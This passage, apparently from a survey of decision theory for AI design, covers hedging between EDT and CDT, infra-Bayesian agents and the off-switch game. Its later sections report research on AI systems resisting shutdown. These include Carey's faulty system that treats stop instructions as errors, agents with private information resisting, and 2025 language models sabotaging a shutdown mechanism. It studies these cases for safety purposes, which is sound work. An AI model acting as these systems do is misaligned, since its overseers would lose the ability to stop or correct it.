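MacAskill and colleagues use hedging to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that an altruistic agent should usually act as EDT recommends even if it has far more confidence in CDT. The argument has three premises:

1. Informed philosophers disagree about EDT and CDT, so an agent should give EDT at least some credence.
2. If many similar agents face similar choices, their existence raises the stakes for EDT but not for CDT.
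3. An agent that is uncertain between theories should hedge, favouring the theory on which more is at stake unless its credence in that theory is much lower.

In their example, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. The predictor is 99 per cent accurate. CDT favours two-boxing by one life. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is 9.9 lives and that of two-boxing is 1.1, so EDT favours one-boxing by 8.8. An agent with a 1 per cent credence in EDT should therefore take both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. The difference under EDT would have to be more than 11.25 times as large to change the result.

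Other agents can raise the stakes. If agents elsewhere reason as this one does, its decision to take one box is evidence that they will too, and that they will save more lives. If its choice raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by one percentage point, just over 1,025 such agents are enough to make one-boxing the better choice. CDT ignores them because this agent has no influence on what they do. The same reasoning applies if the rival to CDT is FDT, which also takes account of connections between similar agents.

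MacAskill and colleagues consider 1,025 a modest number, citing Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. If that many people faced similar choices, the agent's decision would need to raise the chance that each of them one-boxes by only about one in a quadrillion. Nobody could measure a correlation that small, so the agent would have to assume it. The assumption has the same role as an inflated figure for the predictor's accuracy, except that a run of failed predictions could not show it to be wrong.

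The correlation might also be negative, with some agents tending to two-box when this one one-boxes. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an agent with no special reason to think itself unusual should expect more agents to resemble it than to do the opposite, and that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If more agents did the opposite, EDT itself would recommend two-boxing, and even someone almost certain of EDT should take both boxes. This preserves their claim that EDT determines the decision, but the recommended act then depends on whether a tiny correlation is positive or negative.

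In an infinite universe, which several leading cosmological theories imply, the agent would have infinitely many exact copies. Infinitely many people would then be saved whichever choice the copies made, so the two outcomes could not be ranked by ordinary arithmetic. MacAskill and colleagues consider a principle on which one act is better than another if it has greater expected value in every region around the agent beyond a certain size. As the regions expand, the stakes grow without limit according to EDT but remain at one life according to CDT. Any credence in EDT above zero is then enough for its recommendation to prevail.

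Awkwardly, the principle can reverse its ranking of worlds when the same people have the same lives but live at different distances from the agent. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that theories that avoid it leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare. A designer might prefer to limit the system's utility, which would cap the stakes here as it does for a mugger's promises. The wager also does not apply to a system whose goals do not depend on what distant agents achieve, such as one whose only goal is to manage a single warehouse.

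MacAskill's earlier work was more favourable to CDT. He concluded that people's intuitions support EDT less than they seem to, once hedging is taken into account. The two positions are compatible, because someone can think CDT is probably correct and still bet on EDT.

### Comparing value across theories

Adding up different theories' valuations makes sense only if the valuations are on the same scale. Moral philosophers struggle to put moral theories on a common scale. If one theory forbids killing one person to save five and another requires it, nothing in either theory determines how the wrongness of the killing under the first compares with the value of the four extra lives under the second.

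MacAskill and colleagues argue that the problem is easier for decision theories. CDT and EDT are both methods for pursuing what an agent already values, and they differ only in the probabilities they use. A life or a dollar can therefore count the same under both. The two theories then agree about every choice in which acts are correlated only with what they cause.

Critics could object that this choice of scale unfairly favours EDT. A similar dispute arises between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which divides that total by the number of people. If one sets the scales so that the two theories agree in a world with one person, then in a world of a billion people the total view gives an extra unit of welfare for everyone a billion times as much weight as the average view does, so the average view almost never prevails.

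MacAskill and colleagues answer the charge that EDT must always win on the common scale with a case in which CDT wins, though they expect such cases to be rare. An agent can take $10,000 for charity and may also find $20,000 in the opaque box. Its evil twin, whose decision always matches its own, faces the same choice with half the money and gives its winnings to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as the charity does good. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, CDT favours two-boxing by $10,000. EDT would favour one-boxing by $9,600 without the twin, but favours it by only $4,800 with the twin.

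One could instead rescale each theory's valuations so that the gap between the best and worst act is always 1. With two acts and two theories, the agent would then follow the theory in which it had more credence. This would protect the agent from exaggerated stakes, but a stick of gum would count as much as a million lives, which removes the original reason for hedging.

Decision theories that value options in the same unit may still not be comparable. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless theory values a policy of paying at $4,950, while CDT, applied after the coin has landed tails, values paying at −$100. By the credence-weighting rule, an agent should pay if its credence in the updateless theory is above about 2 per cent. But the updateless figure is an average over both outcomes of the coin toss, while CDT's figure covers only tails, and someone has to decide whether the two are comparable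 at all.

Some theories provide no numerical values to weight, because they only rank the options or imply that none of them is rational. Some causal theorists accept the latter when no choice is ratifiable. MacAskill describes a similar problem with moral theories. If the options are incomparable under one theory, their expected value is undefined, even if the agent has only a 1 per cent credence in that theory. He proposes first identifying which acts are rationally permissible under each theory and then combining the results, so that a theory that permits everything would have no effect on the choice.

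### A rule for choosing the rule

An agent that is unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure about how to combine them. MacAskill shows that the credence-weighting rule itself has a causal and an evidential version. His example is Sophie, who has 51 per cent credence in EDT and 49 per cent in CDT. According to both theories, one-boxing is worth about 2 million lives. Two-boxing is worth 1 million according to EDT and 3 million according to CDT.

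On the causal version, two-boxing is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million lives at Sophie's present credences, so she should take one box. But she considers herself typical and regards the way typical people choose as evidence about which theory is right, so taking both boxes would raise her credence in CDT to 60 per cent. On the evidential version, which uses that credence, two-boxing is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million lives, so she should take both. MacAskill prefers the causal version because an agent following the evidential one can foresee that doing so will save fewer lives.

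Someone uncertain between the versions needs a third-level rule, and may be uncertain about that too. MacAskill replies that the rival rules usually give the same answer, so most agents can stop after a level or two. He also constructs a case in which the agent can never stop. The agent has a credence of 18/23 in a risk-neutral rule and 5/23 in a risk-averse rule that takes the square root of each value before averaging. The risk-neutral rule ranks act A above act B by 1 unit, while the risk-averse rule ranks B above A by 4.

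At the next level, the risk-neutral calculation scores A at 18/23 and B at 20/23, so it favours B. The risk-averse calculation scores A at 18/23 and B at 10/23, so it favours A by four times as much. The agent faces the same problem with the acts reversed, and the answer alternates forever. MacAskill concludes that in such a case there is no fact about which act is most rational, but a program in that position would still have to do something.

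The economist Philip Trammell has proposed solving this problem by looking for a *fixed point*, a value on which the successive levels converge. Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and an agent is evenly divided between a rule that takes the expected value and a cautious rule that averages the expected value with the worst possible value. The first rule scores the act at 1/2 and the second at 1/4. Applying both rules to those two scores gives 3/8 and 5/16, and applying them again gives 11/32 and 21/64. The scores converge on 1/3, which the agent can treat as the value of the act.

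Trammell proves that this always happens under certain conditions. The agent must consider finitely many rules and use the same ones at every level. Each rule must score every act on a common scale and respond smoothly to small changes. When the scores from one level differ, each rule must also assign a new score strictly between the highest and the lowest.

MacAskill's alternating case does not use a common scale in this sense. If the risk-averse rule instead scores each act by the sure amount it ranks as equal to that act, A scores about 0.61 and B about 0.19. Under the risk-neutral rule, A scores 0.78 and B 0.87. One level further up, both rules favour A.

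The conditions exclude some familiar rules, such as one that always assigns the worst possible score. Because this pessimistic rule's score never moves toward the others, it can determine the result even when the agent gives the rule little credence. Suppose an act has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, and the agent gives the rule 1 per cent credence at every level. The pessimistic score stays at zero, and each further level lowers the expected value by another 1 per cent. After enough levels, the agent prefers a certain gain of 0.0001 to the act. A designer can prevent this by ruling out such rules, but that means being certain that they are wrong.

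The agent could avoid most of this machinery by acting on whichever theory it finds most credible, which is called My Favourite Theory. The agent would then need no common scale, and if it favoured CDT it would ignore the blackmail letter however much money was at stake. But it would also risk a million lives for a stick of gum if its credence in CDT were 51 per cent. The result can also depend on how one counts theories. An agent that gives 20 per cent credence to each of three versions of CDT and 40 per cent to EDT will follow EDT, although it is 60 per cent confident that some version of CDT is right. And an agent may doubt that following its favourite theory is the right response to uncertainty, which restarts the regress.

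Other philosophers stop the regress by holding that one rule for handling uncertainty applies to every agent, including those that doubt it. The credence-weighting rule is a natural candidate. A causal decision theorist can ask why causal decision theory should not apply directly to agents that doubt it, which would make hedging unnecessary.

In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) argues that designers of AI systems face a parallel regress when they decide how a system should handle such uncertainty. Robinson argues that existing strategies stop the regress at a point that is either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and proposes a new strategy. A designer who adopts the credence-weighting rule has to choose which theories to include and a scale for comparing them. Any theory left out has no influence on the system's choices, however large the stakes.

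## Choosing the assumption that does least harm if false

To use the credence-weighting rule, a designer has to give each theory a probability, and may have no good basis for one. The designer can instead compare how much harm each assumption would do if it were false.

Suppose an evidential agent will face Newcomb's problem with $900,000 in the transparent box, and its designer must build in the assumption that the predictor is either 80 or 100 per cent accurate. Assuming 100 when the truth is 80 costs an average of $300,000, as before. Assuming 80 when the truth is 100 costs $100,000, because the agent takes both boxes and gets $900,000 instead of $1,000,000. Assuming 80 therefore does less harm. With $700,000 in the transparent box, wrongly assuming 100 costs an average of $100,000 and wrongly assuming 80 costs $300,000, so it is safer to assume 100. The designer needs to know the sums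 of money, but not how likely either accuracy is.

### Worley's rule

In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) proposes that when researchers trying to align artificial general intelligence (AGI) with human interests cannot avoid making an assumption, they should pick the one least likely to make an unsafe design look safe. Researchers can err by rejecting a design that would have worked (a false negative) or by accepting one that will fail (a false positive). Worley considers false positives far worse because he expects AGI to turn out either very well or catastrophically, with little in between.

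Worley would first remove every assumption a design can do without. If a design works only when five independent conditions hold, and each is 90 per cent likely, it has a 59 per cent chance of working. Removing one condition raises the chance to 66 per cent. Some assumptions will remain, because people can justify a belief only by relying on other beliefs. Worley argues that nobody can reliably judge how likely these remaining assumptions are to be true, so researchers need another basis for choosing among them.

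His main example is whether there are moral facts. People's values conflict, and an AGI that acts for them needs some way to settle the conflicts. Its designers could assume any of three positions:

- **Realism** is the view that there are moral facts. The designers build a system that looks for these facts and settles conflicts by them. If there are none, or nobody can know them, the system may never find any guidance, or it may mistake an arbitrary principle for a fact and impose it on people who would hate the result.
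- **Anti-realism** is the view that there are no moral facts. If this is false, the system will ignore facts that it should have used. It might still act on them indirectly, because they may have shaped the human values that it learns.
- **Scepticism** leaves the matter open. If people can in fact know whether there are moral facts, a sceptical system will be slower to use that knowledge, but it can still change its mind.

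Worley recommends scepticism, which makes alignment harder because the system has to settle conflicts without knowing which moral claims are true. He suggests that designers adopt particular norms for settling these conflicts without claiming that the norms are correct, and he leaves the choice of norms to future research. Those norms could introduce a harmful assumption, so his rule would have to be applied to them as well.

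Worley departs from his own rule on whether to assume that an AGI will have a mind. If designers assume that it won't, they will control it through its algorithms and behaviour, and he expects those methods to work just as well if it does have one. If they assume that it will, they may also try to influence it through its understanding of the world, which he thinks would fail on a mindless system. The rule therefore favours assuming that there is no mind. Worley recommends the opposite because he doubts that control through algorithms and behaviour can succeed. A measure of good behaviour tends to become less accurate when developers optimise for it, and early AI researchers found hand-written rules too complex to get right.

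That forecast is open to question. Developers now shape language models largely through their behaviour, for example by having people choose the better of two answers and training the model on those choices, though this may not work on much more capable systems. A system also probably doesn't need a mind for people to influence it through its understanding. In the AISI reruns, a written warning about harm to real people greatly reduced how often Mythos 5 launched its attack, without anyone having to settle whether the model was conscious.

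Worley's rule has its own built-in assumption that rejecting a good design does little harm. Suppose that launching an unsafe system does 1,000 units of harm and rejecting a safe one does 1. Developers should then launch only if they are at least 99.9 per cent sure that the system is safe. If rejecting a safe one does 100 units of harm, perhaps because a less careful developer will launch something else, the threshold falls to about 91 per cent. People who disagree about how much harm delay does can apply the same rule and choose different assumptions.

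### Choosing by the worst case

The designer in the Newcomb example could give the agent a range of possible accuracies for the predictor, from 80 to 100 per cent, instead of a single figure. The agent would have no view about which accuracy is more likely, and would judge each choice by its worst expected payoff. For one-boxing, that is $800,000, when the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. For two-boxing, it is the visible sum, when the predictor is perfect. The agent would therefore take both boxes when the visible sum is more than $800,000.

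Decision theorists call this rule *maximin* because it maximises the minimum. An agent has *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, when it assigns no single probability to something it is uncertain about. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of how an agent can learn and plan when some of its uncertainty is Knightian. Manish Aryal and colleagues describe a simple working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

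Each of the agent's hypotheses consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a weight λ and a fixed amount b. If f is the reward in each history, the hypothesis gives a plan the value:

a(f) = λ × E_μ[f] + b

Here E_μ[f] is the average reward according to μ. For each plan, the agent calculates this value under every hypothesis in its set and keeps the lowest, called the *lower expectation*. It then follows the plan with the highest lower expectation. A designer who has probabilities for some hypotheses can average those hypotheses into one before the agent takes the minimum. If the set contains only one hypothesis, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues confirmed that such an agent made the same choices as a standard Bayesian agent in four simple tests.

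The agent uses the fixed amount b when it learns something. Suppose a hypothesis gives a coin an even chance of landing heads, and the agent's plan would have earned 10 after heads. If the coin lands tails, an ordinary Bayesian would drop the heads outcome from its calculation, but this agent adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to b and halves the weight on the tails outcome. An action that earns 4 after tails then scores 0.5 × 4 + 5 = 7, which is what the whole plan was worth before the toss. The agent also rescales its scores, which does not change their order. This method keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it judged best at the start, much like an updateless agent's, so a poor initial set of hypotheses can keep affecting what it does.

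In one experiment the agent chose repeatedly between two levers. It knew that the first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so it always pulled the second lever. It would do so even if the first had long paid out more often. This is sensible if an opponent is trying to make the first lever look attractive. But if the true probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent misses an average of 0.3 payouts per pull and never switches.

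### The trap experiment

In a second experiment, agents had two levers. One gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agents had to find out which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 lever also carried a small chance of a 1,000 loss.

The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which lever paid more, but did not assign a probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with "greedy" Bayesian agents, which always pull the lever with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less an agent could expect to earn than if it had known which world it was in.

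| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian that knew the odds, and far better than one that was badly wrong about them. Another Bayesian agent explored by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs. It also did badly with the wrong prior, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian.

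The regret figures fit a run of 100 pulls and a trap that goes off on 1 per cent of them. The higher-reward lever is worth 0.7 per pull in a safe world and 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 in a risky one. The other lever is worth 0.3 in both, so the infra-Bayesian agent prefers it once the agent can tell the levers apart. In a safe world, the agent then gets 0.4 less per pull than it could, or about 40 less over the run.

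A Bayesian agent that gives the risky world a probability of r values the higher-reward lever at 0.7 − 10r, and avoids it if r is above 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent that thought the two worlds equally likely would therefore have been just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, and would have given up just as much reward in safe worlds. The experiment shows that a designer can make an agent cautious without choosing a prior, but not that Bayesian agents are reckless, since the one that failed gave the risky world a prior of 1 per cent when the true figure was 99 per cent.

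Aryal and colleagues also tested the infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem, where it made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's true accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no false assumption to overcome. The result shows that the agent can take account of a predictor that responds to its policy. Testing its robustness would require giving it a range of accuracies, or a wrong one.

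The contents of that range would matter a great deal. Suppose the transparent box holds $700,000 and the agent considers accuracies from 80 to 100 per cent, so it takes one box. If the predictor is no better than chance, the agent gets an average of $500,000 instead of the $1,200,000 it would average by taking both. If a designer widens the range to include 50 per cent, the agent will take both boxes, but this costs it $300,000 if the predictor is perfect. The agent could also add hypotheses as it thinks of them, as an open-minded updateless agent would, but it would have no protection against a possibility until it thought of it.

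The designer also cannot include every possible world in the set. If the set contains a world in which every plan ends in the same disaster, and nothing worse can happen, all plans have the same lower expectation and the agent cannot choose between them. If it contains a world in which refusing a stranger's demand for money leads to disaster, the agent will pay him, however unlikely that world is, because maximin ignores how likely each hypothesis is. The designer therefore has to leave out some remote possibilities, and each omission is an assumption that the agent's observations cannot correct.

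### Letting a human decide

A system with a false premise may do little harm if a person can stop it. But the system usually has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve its goal once switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason.

In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let U be the action's value to the human, and let switching the robot off have a value of 0.

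*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely.

- **Book at once:** the average value is 10.
- **Switch off:** the value is 0.
- **Ask Alice:** there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants the hotel, and its average value in that case is 30. Otherwise she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

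Rob should ask. If Alice approves exactly when U is at least 0, asking gives her U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. This is never less than she would get from booking at once or from switching off, so whatever Rob believes about U, the average from asking is at least as high as from either alternative. It is higher than both if he thinks U could be either positive or negative.

He should ask even if he is fairly sure of the answer. Suppose he thinks the value is between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The advantage is small because Alice will rarely refuse, and when she does, the hotel would have done her little harm.

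### When the human makes mistakes

This result assumes that Alice always gives the answer that is best for her. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. Asking is then worth 18 − 26ε for the less confident Rob and 40.5 − 41ε for the more confident one.

| How often Alice's answer is wrong | Less confident Rob: value of asking (booking is worth 10) | More confident Rob: value of asking (booking is worth 40) |
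|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 24.1 |

The less confident Rob should ask Alice unless she is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. The more confident Rob should stop asking once her error rate passes about 1.2 per cent, the figure Neth gives. If he wrongly assumes that she never makes mistakes, he will ask anyway, and at an error rate of 10 per cent she loses 3.6 on average as a result. The loss could be much greater in other cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

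They also analyse a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She approves an action worth U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it gains the following amount by waiting instead of doing what otherwise seems best:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

The term E[π′(U)] measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's value, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last part of the formula is the robot's expected loss if it were overruled equally often at random. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the robot is unsure and the human responds to the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the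 original assumptions are usually unrealistic.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Any further uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

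Neth argues that building in the premise that humans are always right is unpromising, although Worley's rule might seem to favour it because the off switch keeps working even if the premise is false. Many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of human psychology, and an AI system that could not represent people misreporting what they want would perform badly at them. But a system that allows for human error will defer only if its prior beliefs about people's preferences are uncertain enough. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying those preferences correctly, and Neth thinks that specifying the right prior is probably just as hard.

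His objection is about deferring to Alice, not learning from her. If Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the confident Rob loses nothing by listening to her answer, but he should then book the hotel whatever she says. Alice therefore cannot stop him, even though he still values information.

The mathematical link between the two also holds only if the robot maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. No real system can be sure of that, because exact Bayesian updating is often too hard to compute. Neth adds that agents with imprecise credences, or a special concern for the worst case, sometimes turn down free information. Infra-Bayesian updating is designed to prevent conflicts between earlier and later choices, so it may avoid some of these cases. It would not, however, make a worst-case agent defer.

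Suppose the less confident Rob knows only that Alice's error rate is between 0 and 50 per cent. If he treats every rate in that range as equally likely, asking is worth 18 − 26 × 0.25 = 11.5, so he asks. If he considers only the worst case, asking is worth 18 − 26 × 0.5 = 5, so he books without asking. But the same worst-case rule would lead him to ask if he trusted Alice completely and had no probabilities for the value of the hotel, because booking could then be worth as little as −40, whereas asking could never be worth less than 0. A designer who combines worst-case choice with deference therefore has to be careful about which quantities to leave without a probability.

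In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn the human's preferences from her past choices. They prove that if the human sometimes makes mistakes, deferring is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of her preferences. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 of her choices, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues warn against using ordinary neural networks in this role because they also produce single estimates. Their proof assumes that the human and the robot share the same prior and both know this, which Benavoli and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

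A robot may also have sources of information other than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its switch, gather the information it needs, and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such sources among the conditions for their result. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues have shown that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. Such a robot shares the human's goals, but it thinks she would press the switch only because she doesn't know what it knows.

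### A fault in the reward model

Rob doesn't know how much Alice would like the hotel, but he is right about what her answers mean and how her preferences determine what is good for her. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens when a programmer gets the second part wrong.

In his example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 to people with one kind of preference and −50 to people with another. The system correctly assigns equal probability to the two kinds. But one time in ten, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, and the system calculates that the risky action is worth 54 to the second kind of person.

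A faulty system always takes the risky action, because it calculates an expected value of at least 2 for that action whatever the person wants. In 5 per cent of cases the action does 50 units of harm, for an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other 95 per cent can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 to the average, so people would be better off without the system.

An off switch does not help if the system decides whether to obey it. The system is unsure which of two kinds of person it is serving, but it expects a higher reward from continuing in either case, so it treats the instruction to stop as a mistake. It allows for uncertainty about people's preferences but not about the formula that converts them into rewards, so that formula is the built-in assumption.

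Programmers could instead make the system obey the switch automatically. The person can then ask for the safe action and switch off any system that starts on the risky one. Nine in ten systems earn 1 and the rest earn nothing, so the average is 0.9. But if a faulty system finds a way to take the risky action without anyone being able to press the switch, it will do so, and the average is again a loss of 2.5.

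Carey examines two ways to remove the system's incentive to avoid the switch. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes systems that work properly shut down too, so nobody benefits from them. The second, utility indifference, gives the system as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch would lose the system some reward. If it would gain even a trivial amount, for example by using the switch's parts for something else, it will avoid the switch.

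Testing the model against people's behaviour may not reveal the fault either. Milli and colleagues had proposed that a system follow instructions for a trial period, and afterwards act on its own judgement only if its model had predicted those instructions accurately. Carey imagines a system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and represents them as one action. It correctly predicts that people will ask for that action every time, so it passes the test, and then always carries out the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, nobody will be able to stop the system.

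Carey concludes that the off switch should not depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He recommends a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that watches for shutdown instructions and overrides everything else. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Designers would then be assuming only that a few parts are correct, which is much safer than assuming a flawless model of human values. However, Carey does not know how to remove the incentive reliably.

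Later work has found other ways a robot can misread people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that some actions cannot reveal a person's goal even if the person acts perfectly. Suppose a robot thinks a diner is equally likely to want only fish or to be just as happy with vegetables. If the diner orders fish, the probability the robot assigns to the diner wanting only fish rises from one half to two thirds, because the other kind of diner would have ordered fish half the time. Being more confident that the diner is rational cannot raise that probability further.

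Developers also wrongly assume that everyone can rank every pair of options when they make people choose between two answers and do not let them reply that they cannot compare them. Someone who cannot compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that such a person will appear irrational to the system. The system then has less reason to defer to people, although they have made no mistake.

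### Making shutdown a priority of its own

All these versions of the off-switch game involve a system that is already trying to do what is best for a human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that nobody knows how to build such a system, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it will accept changes to the goal.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon would instead give shutdown instructions *lexical priority*, which means that no amount of success at other tasks can make up for disobeying one. Giving shutdown a fixed value does not work, because the system will try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button if the value is −5 and try to get them to press it if the value is 5. The value has to depend on what the person has asked for. It also has to outweigh everything else, because a system that values obedience at 100 will disobey for a task worth 150.

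A system with lexical priorities can stop without being uncertain about its goals. But if it applies the priority to probabilities as well, it will give up any amount of useful work for a tiny reduction in the chance of missing an instruction. It also has to recognise correctly what counts as an instruction and what counts as shutting down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities guarantees that a system accepts correction in a one-round off-switch game. The proof defines a working switch as one for which an "off" reply leads to a state in which the system is off. Carey's system that confuses two actions could wrongly classify its switch as meeting this definition.

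Developers may also find it hard to give a language model the intended priorities. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Developers usually intend the system prompt to take precedence over the user's message. Yet most of the models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.
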